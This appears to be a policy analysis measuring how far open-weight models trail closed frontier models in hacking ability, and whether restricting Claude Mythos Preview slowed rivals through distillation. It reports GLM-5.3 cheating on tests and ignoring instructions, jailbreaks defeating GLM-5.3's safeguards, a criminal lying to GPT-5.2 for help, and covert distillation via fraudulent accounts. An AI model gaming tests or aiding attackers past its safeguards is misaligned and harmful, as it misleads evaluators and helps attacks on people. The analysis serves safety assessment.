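| A 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |

These are developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. Still, AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 with V4-Pro. On short tasks, where one lucky attempt is enough, the extra attempts could make up for some of the lag. They would help less on a long attack if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

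### Pooled scales

AISI compared models on one set of tasks at a time. CAISI instead combines several benchmarks into one scale, using a method that psychologists developed for human exams. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability, θᵢ, and each task's difficulty, δⱼ, by finding the values that best fit the results. The odds that a model solves a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its charts so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds by ten. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 4, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, or a 71 percent chance.

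With such a scale, researchers can compare models that did not all take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI's cyber scale combined two older benchmarks with two harder ones. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the script engine of the Chrome browser. CTF-Archive consists of difficult "capture the flag" problems, security puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. These were the scores on the harder benchmarks, in percent:

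| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI used this scale to find that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. CAISI and AISI used different tasks, so their agreement lends the result some support. GLM-5.2 was further behind in overall ability than in hacking. On CAISI's scale for overall ability, it was closest to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

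A single number for cyber ability hides differences between skills. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits but slightly behind it on the puzzles. No pair of θ values could reproduce both results, so the pooled scale is a compromise between them.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks, but Epoch calculates the lag differently. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

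Suppose closed model A comes out on 1 January, a better closed model B on 1 April, and an open-weight model equal to A on 1 June. Subtracting A's release date from the open-weight model's gives a lag of five months. Under Epoch's rule, the lag on 1 June is two months, because it is counted from 1 April, when the first model better than A came out. If no stronger open-weight model appears, the lag reaches four months by 1 August.

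Epoch estimates that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, open-weight models lagged behind closed models in general ability by an average of four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To account for uncertainty, Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the data. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of these samples. If Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months, which is 50 percent longer.

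Jaeho Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate cyber index. It finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October 2026. A week later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the lag as the gap between "today's best open-weight model" and earlier closed models. If the lag is measured up to the present, nearly two months of it came after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

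### Whether the gap is shrinking

The lag AISI measured for hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July. For general ability, the average lag measured by Epoch rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Ihle and colleagues found that the general gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

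Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, suggest that such disagreements arise because the size of the gap depends on when it is measured. In their account, a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, and then others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras and compare how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. The time halved from one era to the next. But this measures progress toward a fixed target, and closed developers had released better models by the time open-weight ones reached it.

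The gap also varies between open-weight developers. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general ability and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The shorter lag is the relevant measure of how soon a capability can spread.

The time lag between closed and open-weight models can shorten without the gap in ability shrinking. If closed models start to improve faster, they can gain as much ability in four months as they used to in six.

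A model's "time horizon" is the length of the hacking tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on programming tasks from the research group METR give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

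If the horizon doubles every T months, then at time t it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

An open-weight model that trails by L months has the horizon that the frontier had at t − L. The frontier's lead is therefore

H(t) / H(t − L) = 2^(L/T)

| Period | Doubling time T | Lag L | Frontier's lead, 2^(L/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 8 months | 6 to 10 months | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| Mid-2026 | 4.7 months | 4 to 7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |

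On these figures, open-weight models' lag in time fell by about a third, while closed models' lead in task length stayed about the same or grew slightly. In both periods, if the best open-weight model could do a task that takes an expert one hour, the best closed model could do one that takes roughly two hours. Defenders with access to the best closed models would have kept their advantage in tools but had less time to install fixes.

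The result depends on using a doubling time of 8 months for 2025. AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months covers progress since late 2024, so it includes 2025. With a doubling time of 4.7 months for both periods, the frontier's lead in 2025 would have been 2.4 to 4.4 times, and it would have shrunk by mid-2026. But AISI thinks progress sped up, and models released after its November estimate may have lowered the later estimate. In that case, the right doubling time for most of 2025 is between the two estimates. At six months, for example, the lead would have been 2.0 to 3.2 times, only a little more than in mid-2026. It is safer to conclude that the lead shrank less than the lag in months did, and may not have shrunk at all.

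The formula also assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above AISI's trend in April. GLM-5.2 was still near the level of Opus 4.6 in June, so the frontier's true lead over it was probably larger than 2.8 times. AISI could not measure how much larger, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours.

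### Errors that lengthen or shorten the lag

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. AISI did no such tuning, so the real lag may be somewhat shorter than the lag it measured.

Errors in running the model have the same effect. A small setup mistake by the company hosting an open-weight model may make it perform worse than its developer intended. Ihle and colleagues note that such mistakes can be hard to notice. To check its own setup, CAISI reproduced two results that Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2.

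A low token limit may understate the lead of frontier models, because the newest models gain the most from a larger budget. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. The cap seems to have mattered little for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, because AISI matched them to the same closed models when it allowed 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. Nobody knows whether the same would hold for a comparison with Mythos Preview.

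Easy tests make the gap look small. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons showed little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both scored close to the maximum. Harder benchmarks later separated them, but chance can affect the results much more when there are only a few hard tests. Epoch estimated in June that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

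Epoch's cyber index has further problems because it depends on results that others published. For some tests, Epoch had to read the scores off graphs. Some benchmarks give a model one attempt at a task, while OpenAI's cyber ranges count a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Some tasks are also impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of its 898 known flaws would allow the kind of exploit the test requires, so Epoch treats 65 percent as a perfect score.

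Safeguards also complicate comparisons. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters off to measure what the models could do, but the public could use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only with the filters on. CAISI's scores therefore reflect the capabilities available to the developers and perhaps to some vetted users. If a closed model keeps blocking an ordinary customer's requests, a somewhat weaker open-weight model could already be more useful to that customer for hacking.

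CAISI tested the models, including GLM-5.2, without removing the refusals their developers had trained into them. In separate tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose, so its refusals probably didn't lower its ExploitBench score much. The same procedure would understate what an attacker could do with an open-weight model that refused more often, because the attacker could remove the refusals.

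Training aimed at particular benchmarks pushes estimates of the gap the other way, making it look smaller. When a test is public, developers can train a model on it or on similar tasks, which raises the model's score more than its general skill. Ihle and colleagues found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

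None of the 17 benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues used is mainly about hacking, so their results don't justify doubling the cyber lag to correct for this. Some of the private benchmarks had also leaked to closed developers, which would exaggerate the gap. But ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public, so CAISI's estimate of four months may be too short. Models can also cheat during a test, as GLM-5.3 did in tests by the security lab Irregular, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Testers who don't notice the cheating will credit the model with a skill it did not use.

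Unreleased models are harder to account for. Epoch AI warns that it can only score models with enough public test results, and that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models. If a company finishes a model in January and announces it in April, an open-weight model that matches it in August will seem to be four months behind when it is actually seven months behind. Restriction makes such delays more common, so it can shorten the measured lag without helping anyone catch up. Open-weight developers also finish their models before publishing them, but the publication date is the right one to use for measuring the spread of a capability, as it was for GLM-5.2.

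Even when outsiders have tested a restricted model, there may be more than one plausible date from which to measure the lag behind it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April and put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale on 9 June. The lag measured from April is the time since selected defenders first had the ability. Starting from June shortens the lag by two months and is more useful for comparing rivals with what the public can buy.

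The name Mythos Preview also covers several versions. An early version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, but the one Glasswing's partners received was much stronger. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, an earlier version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. The later version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. An open-weight model could therefore match one version of Mythos Preview and still be well behind another.

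## How soon other models matched Claude Mythos Preview

In July, nobody knew whether AISI's estimate of four to seven months would hold for Claude Mythos Preview. By early December, testers had published enough results to follow its level of ability from 7 April onwards.

Other models matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits and at attacking whole networks, but not at the same time. Mythos Preview may not have been far ahead at finding flaws to begin with.

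### What Mythos Preview could do

In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs and solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had solved a puzzle at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones was still improving when runs reached their 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have taken it further.

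It failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure isn't evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In AISI results from May, the stronger version that Glasswing's partners used completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A rival that equalled AISI's first result had therefore not yet matched the model Anthropic was holding back.

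Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. It assessed the claims about writing exploits and finding flaws separately, and found strong evidence for the claim about exploits. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90 percent confidence interval of one to five months. Mythos Preview could often develop an exploit as far as arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Earlier models rarely managed this.

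Mythos Preview beat every model Anthropic compared it with on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two harder benchmarks that appeared in the weeks after its launch.

The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. However, Glasswing's members were using the model for free, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

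In curl, widely used and heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had, though those tools had already checked the code and may have left little to find. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These advantages save people's time, but they are not new abilities that rivals would need months to reproduce.

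SecureWorld's *Alert* made the widely repeated claim that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had matched Mythos at finding bugs. The claim was based on a comparison by the security company Semgrep that covered only one kind of flaw, where a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they asked for. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 32 to 37 percent, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. That is a good result for a free model, but Semgrep did not test writing exploits or attacking a network, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead.

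### The closed rivals

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. In AISI's tests, it completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the first version of Mythos Preview. That is too few runs to show which model is better at the task.

Even the difference between GPT-5.5's two successful runs and the six by the version Glasswing's partners had could be luck. If two equally good models had eight successes between them in twenty runs, chance would split those successes six to two, or more unevenly, about 17 percent of the time. Other tests provide stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 was behind. It never completed Cooling Tower, and it was well behind Mythos Preview when CAISI ran both on ExploitBench.

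OpenAI closed the rest of the gap with GPT-5.5-Cyber, its version for vetted defenders. A chart from AISI's May tests, reproduced by The Decoder, shows GPT-5.5-Cyber reaching the last step of The Last Ones in its best attempt. OpenAI improved the model in June, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that it now beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. A second company therefore had a model of roughly this class within eleven weeks, though it did not offer that version to the public.

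By late July, AISI had seen four publicly released closed models complete The Last Ones. The two best did so in six and seven of their ten runs.

### Kimi K3's single success

The Chinese company Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model and published their first results on 23 July.

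Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76.2 percent. The benchmark awards credit for each stage of an exploit, from crashing the program to taking it over. Kimi K3 earned all its credit on the earlier stages and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

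It did better at attacking a network. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

The American averages are for July's leading models, which were more capable than April's. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Kimi K3's average was only slightly higher than Opus 4.6's, though Kimi K3 finished the attack and Opus 4.6 never did.

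One success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so its value to an attacker is hard to judge. If the rate were 10 percent, an attacker would need seven independent attempts for a better-than-even chance of success and 22 for a 90 percent chance. A company with a working security team would probably notice long before the 22nd attempt.

### Three tests of GLM-5.3

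When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it compared the model with Mythos 5 on three public benchmarks, and eWeek reported the scores:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, percent | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench, percent | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, successful exploits | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 came out ahead only on CyberGym, where a model must make a program crash by triggering a described flaw. Epoch had already judged this benchmark too easy to separate the best models. On the two harder tests, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5. Its 54.4 percent on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but Z.ai counted everything the model had achieved on each task across three revisions of the test, which can raise a score but not lower it.

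CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, ahead of Kimi K3. This ranking covers only open-weight models, so it does not show how close GLM-5.3 had come to Mythos Preview.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published a direct comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives their figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A second test had 100 tasks in open-source projects, each requiring the model to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent, Mythos Preview on 6 percent, and Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 on none.

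On ExploitBench, the two success rates are 12.2 and 13.7 percent. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least 1.5 percentage points about half the time. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger than that. The results therefore do not establish that Mythos Preview was better. Both models could sometimes finish a kind of work that the best models of early 2026 could not.

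One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This is one anecdote, and Anthropic chose it, but the result makes it less likely that GLM-5.3 had merely been trained to do well on benchmarks. Anthropic gains customers if people think its models are better than Z.ai's, but it gains support for its policies if people think Z.ai's models are dangerous, so it has reasons both to understate and to overstate what GLM-5.3 can do.

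GLM-5.3 did less well when the security lab Irregular tested it on whole attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, but it trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

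Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes CyScenarioBench, the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of its runs on that suite and Mythos 5 completed 36.7 percent, according to Anthropic figures collected by Epoch. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. Even if it had completed those three on every attempt, its success rate would have been only 23 percent, and the true rate was probably lower. Unless Irregular had changed the scenarios between the tests, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview at carrying out long attacks, though it had roughly caught up at writing exploits.

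### Why Anthropic and Epoch give different impressions

Anthropic presented GLM-5.3 as nearly equal to Mythos Preview, which was less than five months old when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Epoch's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, which may not contradict Anthropic's assessment.

Epoch dated its finding 16 October, 192 days (6.3 months) after the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, and Epoch counted from the announcement to the date of its finding, the gap would be six to seven months. Anthropic would have got a shorter gap from the same facts by stopping the count in August.

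The figure is also consistent with GLM-5.3 being slightly worse than Mythos Preview. For its general index, Epoch measures a model's lag from the day a significantly better closed model appeared. If GLM-5.3 was level with everything released before 7 April and clearly behind Mythos Preview, the lag again starts on 7 April. If Epoch had judged the two models equal, it would have measured from the release of the next significantly better model. If that was Mythos 5, released on 9 June, the lag on 16 October would have been only 4.2 months.

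Epoch and Anthropic would disagree if Epoch had counted back from GLM-5.3's own release. Six to seven months before late August is late January or February, when the best closed model was something like Opus 4.6. That reading fits less well with Epoch's description of the lag, but if it is right, the choice of tests could explain the difference. Anthropic compared complete exploits, where GLM-5.3 was strongest. Epoch's index combines exploit writing with security puzzles and attacks on networks, and a model can be close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but well behind it at attacking networks.

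### Kimi K3.1 Pro and whole networks

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On 8 December, AISI reported that the model performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the old ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small company network, in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

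A difference of one success is weak evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead, just as it was weak evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. Results this small could easily hide a modest lead for either model. As in AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders.

These tests compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, so any comparison with Mythos Preview is indirect. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on the benchmarks Anthropic ran, and it completed more of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's suite. A model that matches Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks therefore very probably matches Mythos Preview as well.

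By then the best models were well ahead of both. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had not solved it in any run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it, so the models had to find their own. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the current best closed models in 2027.

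### The dates compared

The table counts from 7 April, the day Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. For open-weight models, it uses the date the weights were released or due for release.

| Type | Model | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April | Closest result to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | GPT-5.5 | Later in April | At most 23 days | Completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs; weaker at exploits |
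| Closed | GPT-5.5-Cyber, improved version | By 23 June | 77 days (2.5 months) | Beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks |
| Open-weight | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 days (2.3 months) | No match; close to Opus 4.6 |
| Open-weight | Kimi K3 | 27 July, as planned | 111 days (3.6 months) | Completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs; no complete exploits |
| Open-weight | GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 143 days (4.7 months) | 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 |
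| Open-weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 days (6.9 months) | Level with Mythos 5 on new cyber ranges |

The three later open-weight models are unrestricted sources, and their refusals were little obstacle. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tried. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

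Kimi K3's date in the table may be too late. When AISI and CAISI tested the model, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so Moonshot's own service was arguably an unrestricted source from 16 July, 100 days after Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's date does not need the same change, because Z.ai withheld the most sensitive exploit features from ordinary subscribers during the two-week hold.

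OpenAI vetted the users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, so it was not an unrestricted source. GPT-5.5 is harder to classify. Anyone could buy it, but only with its safeguards on, so it counts as an unrestricted source only to the extent that unvetted users could get the same help from it. One criminal had already obtained a great deal of help from the older GPT-5.2 by lying about his purpose. If lying still worked on GPT-5.5, outsiders had something close to the first tested version of Mythos Preview for network attacks within weeks, and Anthropic's restriction achieved almost nothing against those attacks. They would still have had to wait for a model that could write exploits comparably well. Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale on 9 June, raises the same question, but outsiders who bypassed its filter would have had a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview.

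The early leak through one of Anthropic's vendors matters for the U(c) of the group that got in, and for almost nobody else's.

Not counting access through leaks or bypassed filters, outsiders waited 4.7 months for a model that could write exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview. For attacks on whole networks, the wait was 3.6 months if completing one run in ten is enough, and 6.9 months if the model has to match a Mythos-class model on AISI's newer cyber ranges. These figures are upper limits on the delay caused by restriction.

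The first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview came sooner than some forecasts suggested. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class in 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later. Anthropic's forecast could still prove right, since it was about many companies and Z.ai is only one. In April IAPS guessed that America's adversaries might have Mythos-level models by November, which was about right for network attacks but more than two months too late for exploits.

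The difference between 4.7 and 6.9 months matters because attackers need different things from a model. A skilled group that can already move through a network and lacks only new exploits could use GLM-5.3 from late August. An attacker who needs the model to run the entire attack could use Kimi K3 in the summer, but it succeeded only occasionally, and nothing comparable to Mythos 5 was available to them until November.

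## Whether restricting a model makes others slower to catch up

Outsiders waited months for an open-weight model that matched Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's rivals might have needed just as long to build one if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The wait therefore doesn't show whether the restriction slowed the rivals.

A restriction can slow a rival only by taking away something the rival uses to build its own models. The most likely candidate is the restricted model's answers, which a rival could otherwise buy and copy. A rival's chips and engineers don't depend on who may use Mythos Preview.

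### How distillation works

To copy a skill from a stronger model, a developer sends it many prompts and saves the answers, along with the model's reasoning if that can be extracted. The developer then trains its own model to predict the saved text one token at a time, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks rather than from another model's answers. A computer checks the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

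Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot got 150 to 400 billion tokens this way. Olmo 3, an open American model, had only 20 billion tokens of comparable fine-tuning data, so the copied text could have improved a model noticeably, though DeepSeek's share was probably too small to matter.

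Developers can also use a stronger model's outputs indirectly, in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and some companies have a stronger model write practice tasks. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that grading helps much, because such graders are unreliable and the best models cost too much to run at the scale needed. He thinks copying is most useful when a developer enters a new field and needs a first set of good examples.

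Writing complete exploits was such a field for most developers in April 2026. Between 7 April and 9 June, Anthropic sold no model of this class to the public, so rivals could not buy those first examples from the company. They could still buy answers to train on from weaker sources, namely Anthropic's Opus models and, later in April, GPT-5.5.

Losing access to the strongest model may not slow other developers much. Lambert notes that researchers often get better results with a smaller, less obvious teacher model than with the strongest one. Open-weight models also permit a closer form of copying. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists on-policy distillation among the methods in use, in which the student model writes an answer and the teacher scores it token by token. This normally requires the teacher's probabilities for each token, which commercial services don't fully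 reveal. Anyone can get them from an open-weight model, and an American restriction on a closed model doesn't prevent that.

### Whether blocked answers explain Kimi K3's weak exploits

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

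If Moonshot did copy Fable 5, it could have collected thousands of the model's answers about ordinary programming, but Fable 5's filter would have limited its requests for exploits to refusals or answers from the older Opus 4.8. A model trained on this data would learn to program like Fable 5 without seeing how Fable 5 writes exploits.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that restricted access could explain the model's uneven results. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, scoring 88.3 percent to Fable 5's 88.0. Yet it completed none of the exploits in the British and American tests. The Decoder also notes that the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the tests showed skills that paying customers could rarely have seen or copied.

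Moonshot is unlikely to have trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Because of the June suspension, it had only about 18 days of access to Fable 5 before it released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A company can start collecting data quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Moonshot would also have had to clean the data, train on it and test the result. Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, though it could help later models.

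Moonshot could have copied from older Claude models instead, as Anthropic said it was doing in February. The capabilities Anthropic said Moonshot was targeting at that time were reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and image interpretation, but not hacking. The copied data may have lacked exploits because Moonshot never asked for them, in which case a filter would have had no exploits to block.

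GLM-5.2 is also difficult to reconcile with this explanation. Axios reported that researchers at Graphistry, a security software company, suggested the Z.ai model may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If Graphistry is right, blocked answers should have left GLM-5.2 weaker at hacking than at other work. But CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in overall ability than in hacking.

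The Decoder's explanation might still hold for complete exploits, which GLM-5.2 could not write in the joint tests either. But a simpler explanation is that neither model had yet been trained enough on the hardest part of the job. The tests measured Kimi K3's abilities and can't show what was in its training data.

A model trained on another model's answers can also outperform it. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reports an April test of GLM 5.1, which critics had accused Z.ai of distilling from Opus 4.6. Lebovic gave both models ten break-in tasks based on real flaws that his team had found but not published, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. GLM 5.1 did better, and it could not have memorised the answers because nobody had published them. Even if the accusation is true, Z.ai must have added something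 to what it copied, at least for this kind of hacking.

### Practice on an unchanged base

GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case of a rival gaining this ability. In its model card, Z.ai attributed every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model, including practice on cyber tasks, according to Axios. Of the 869 flaws in ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 could exploit 29 within two hours and GLM-5.3 could exploit 105 (figures collected in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)).

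Z.ai's statement rules out a larger or newer base model as the cause, but not distillation, because post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is when a developer would train on answers copied from another model. Z.ai's technical report on an earlier model, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a base trained on 27 trillion tokens, a middle stage that taught the model to handle long tasks, and post-training that consisted of fine-tuning followed by several stages of reinforcement learning.

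The scores are better evidence against copying. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 40 percent. A rival that sent exploit requests to Fable 5 would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8, the weaker model on this test. Z.ai might have found a way past Fable 5's filter or copied from an OpenAI model, but there is no public evidence of either. Most of the improvement more likely came from practice.

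*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) explains why a developer can train a model through trial and error instead of on a teacher model's answers. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation itself. In his account, copied answers mainly help a model succeed at some tasks early on, which gives reinforcement learning something to strengthen. A developer without a teacher model can have its own model attempt each task many times, then train it on the attempts that succeed. This takes more computing power but works, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it trained one version of its R1 reasoning model without any starting examples.

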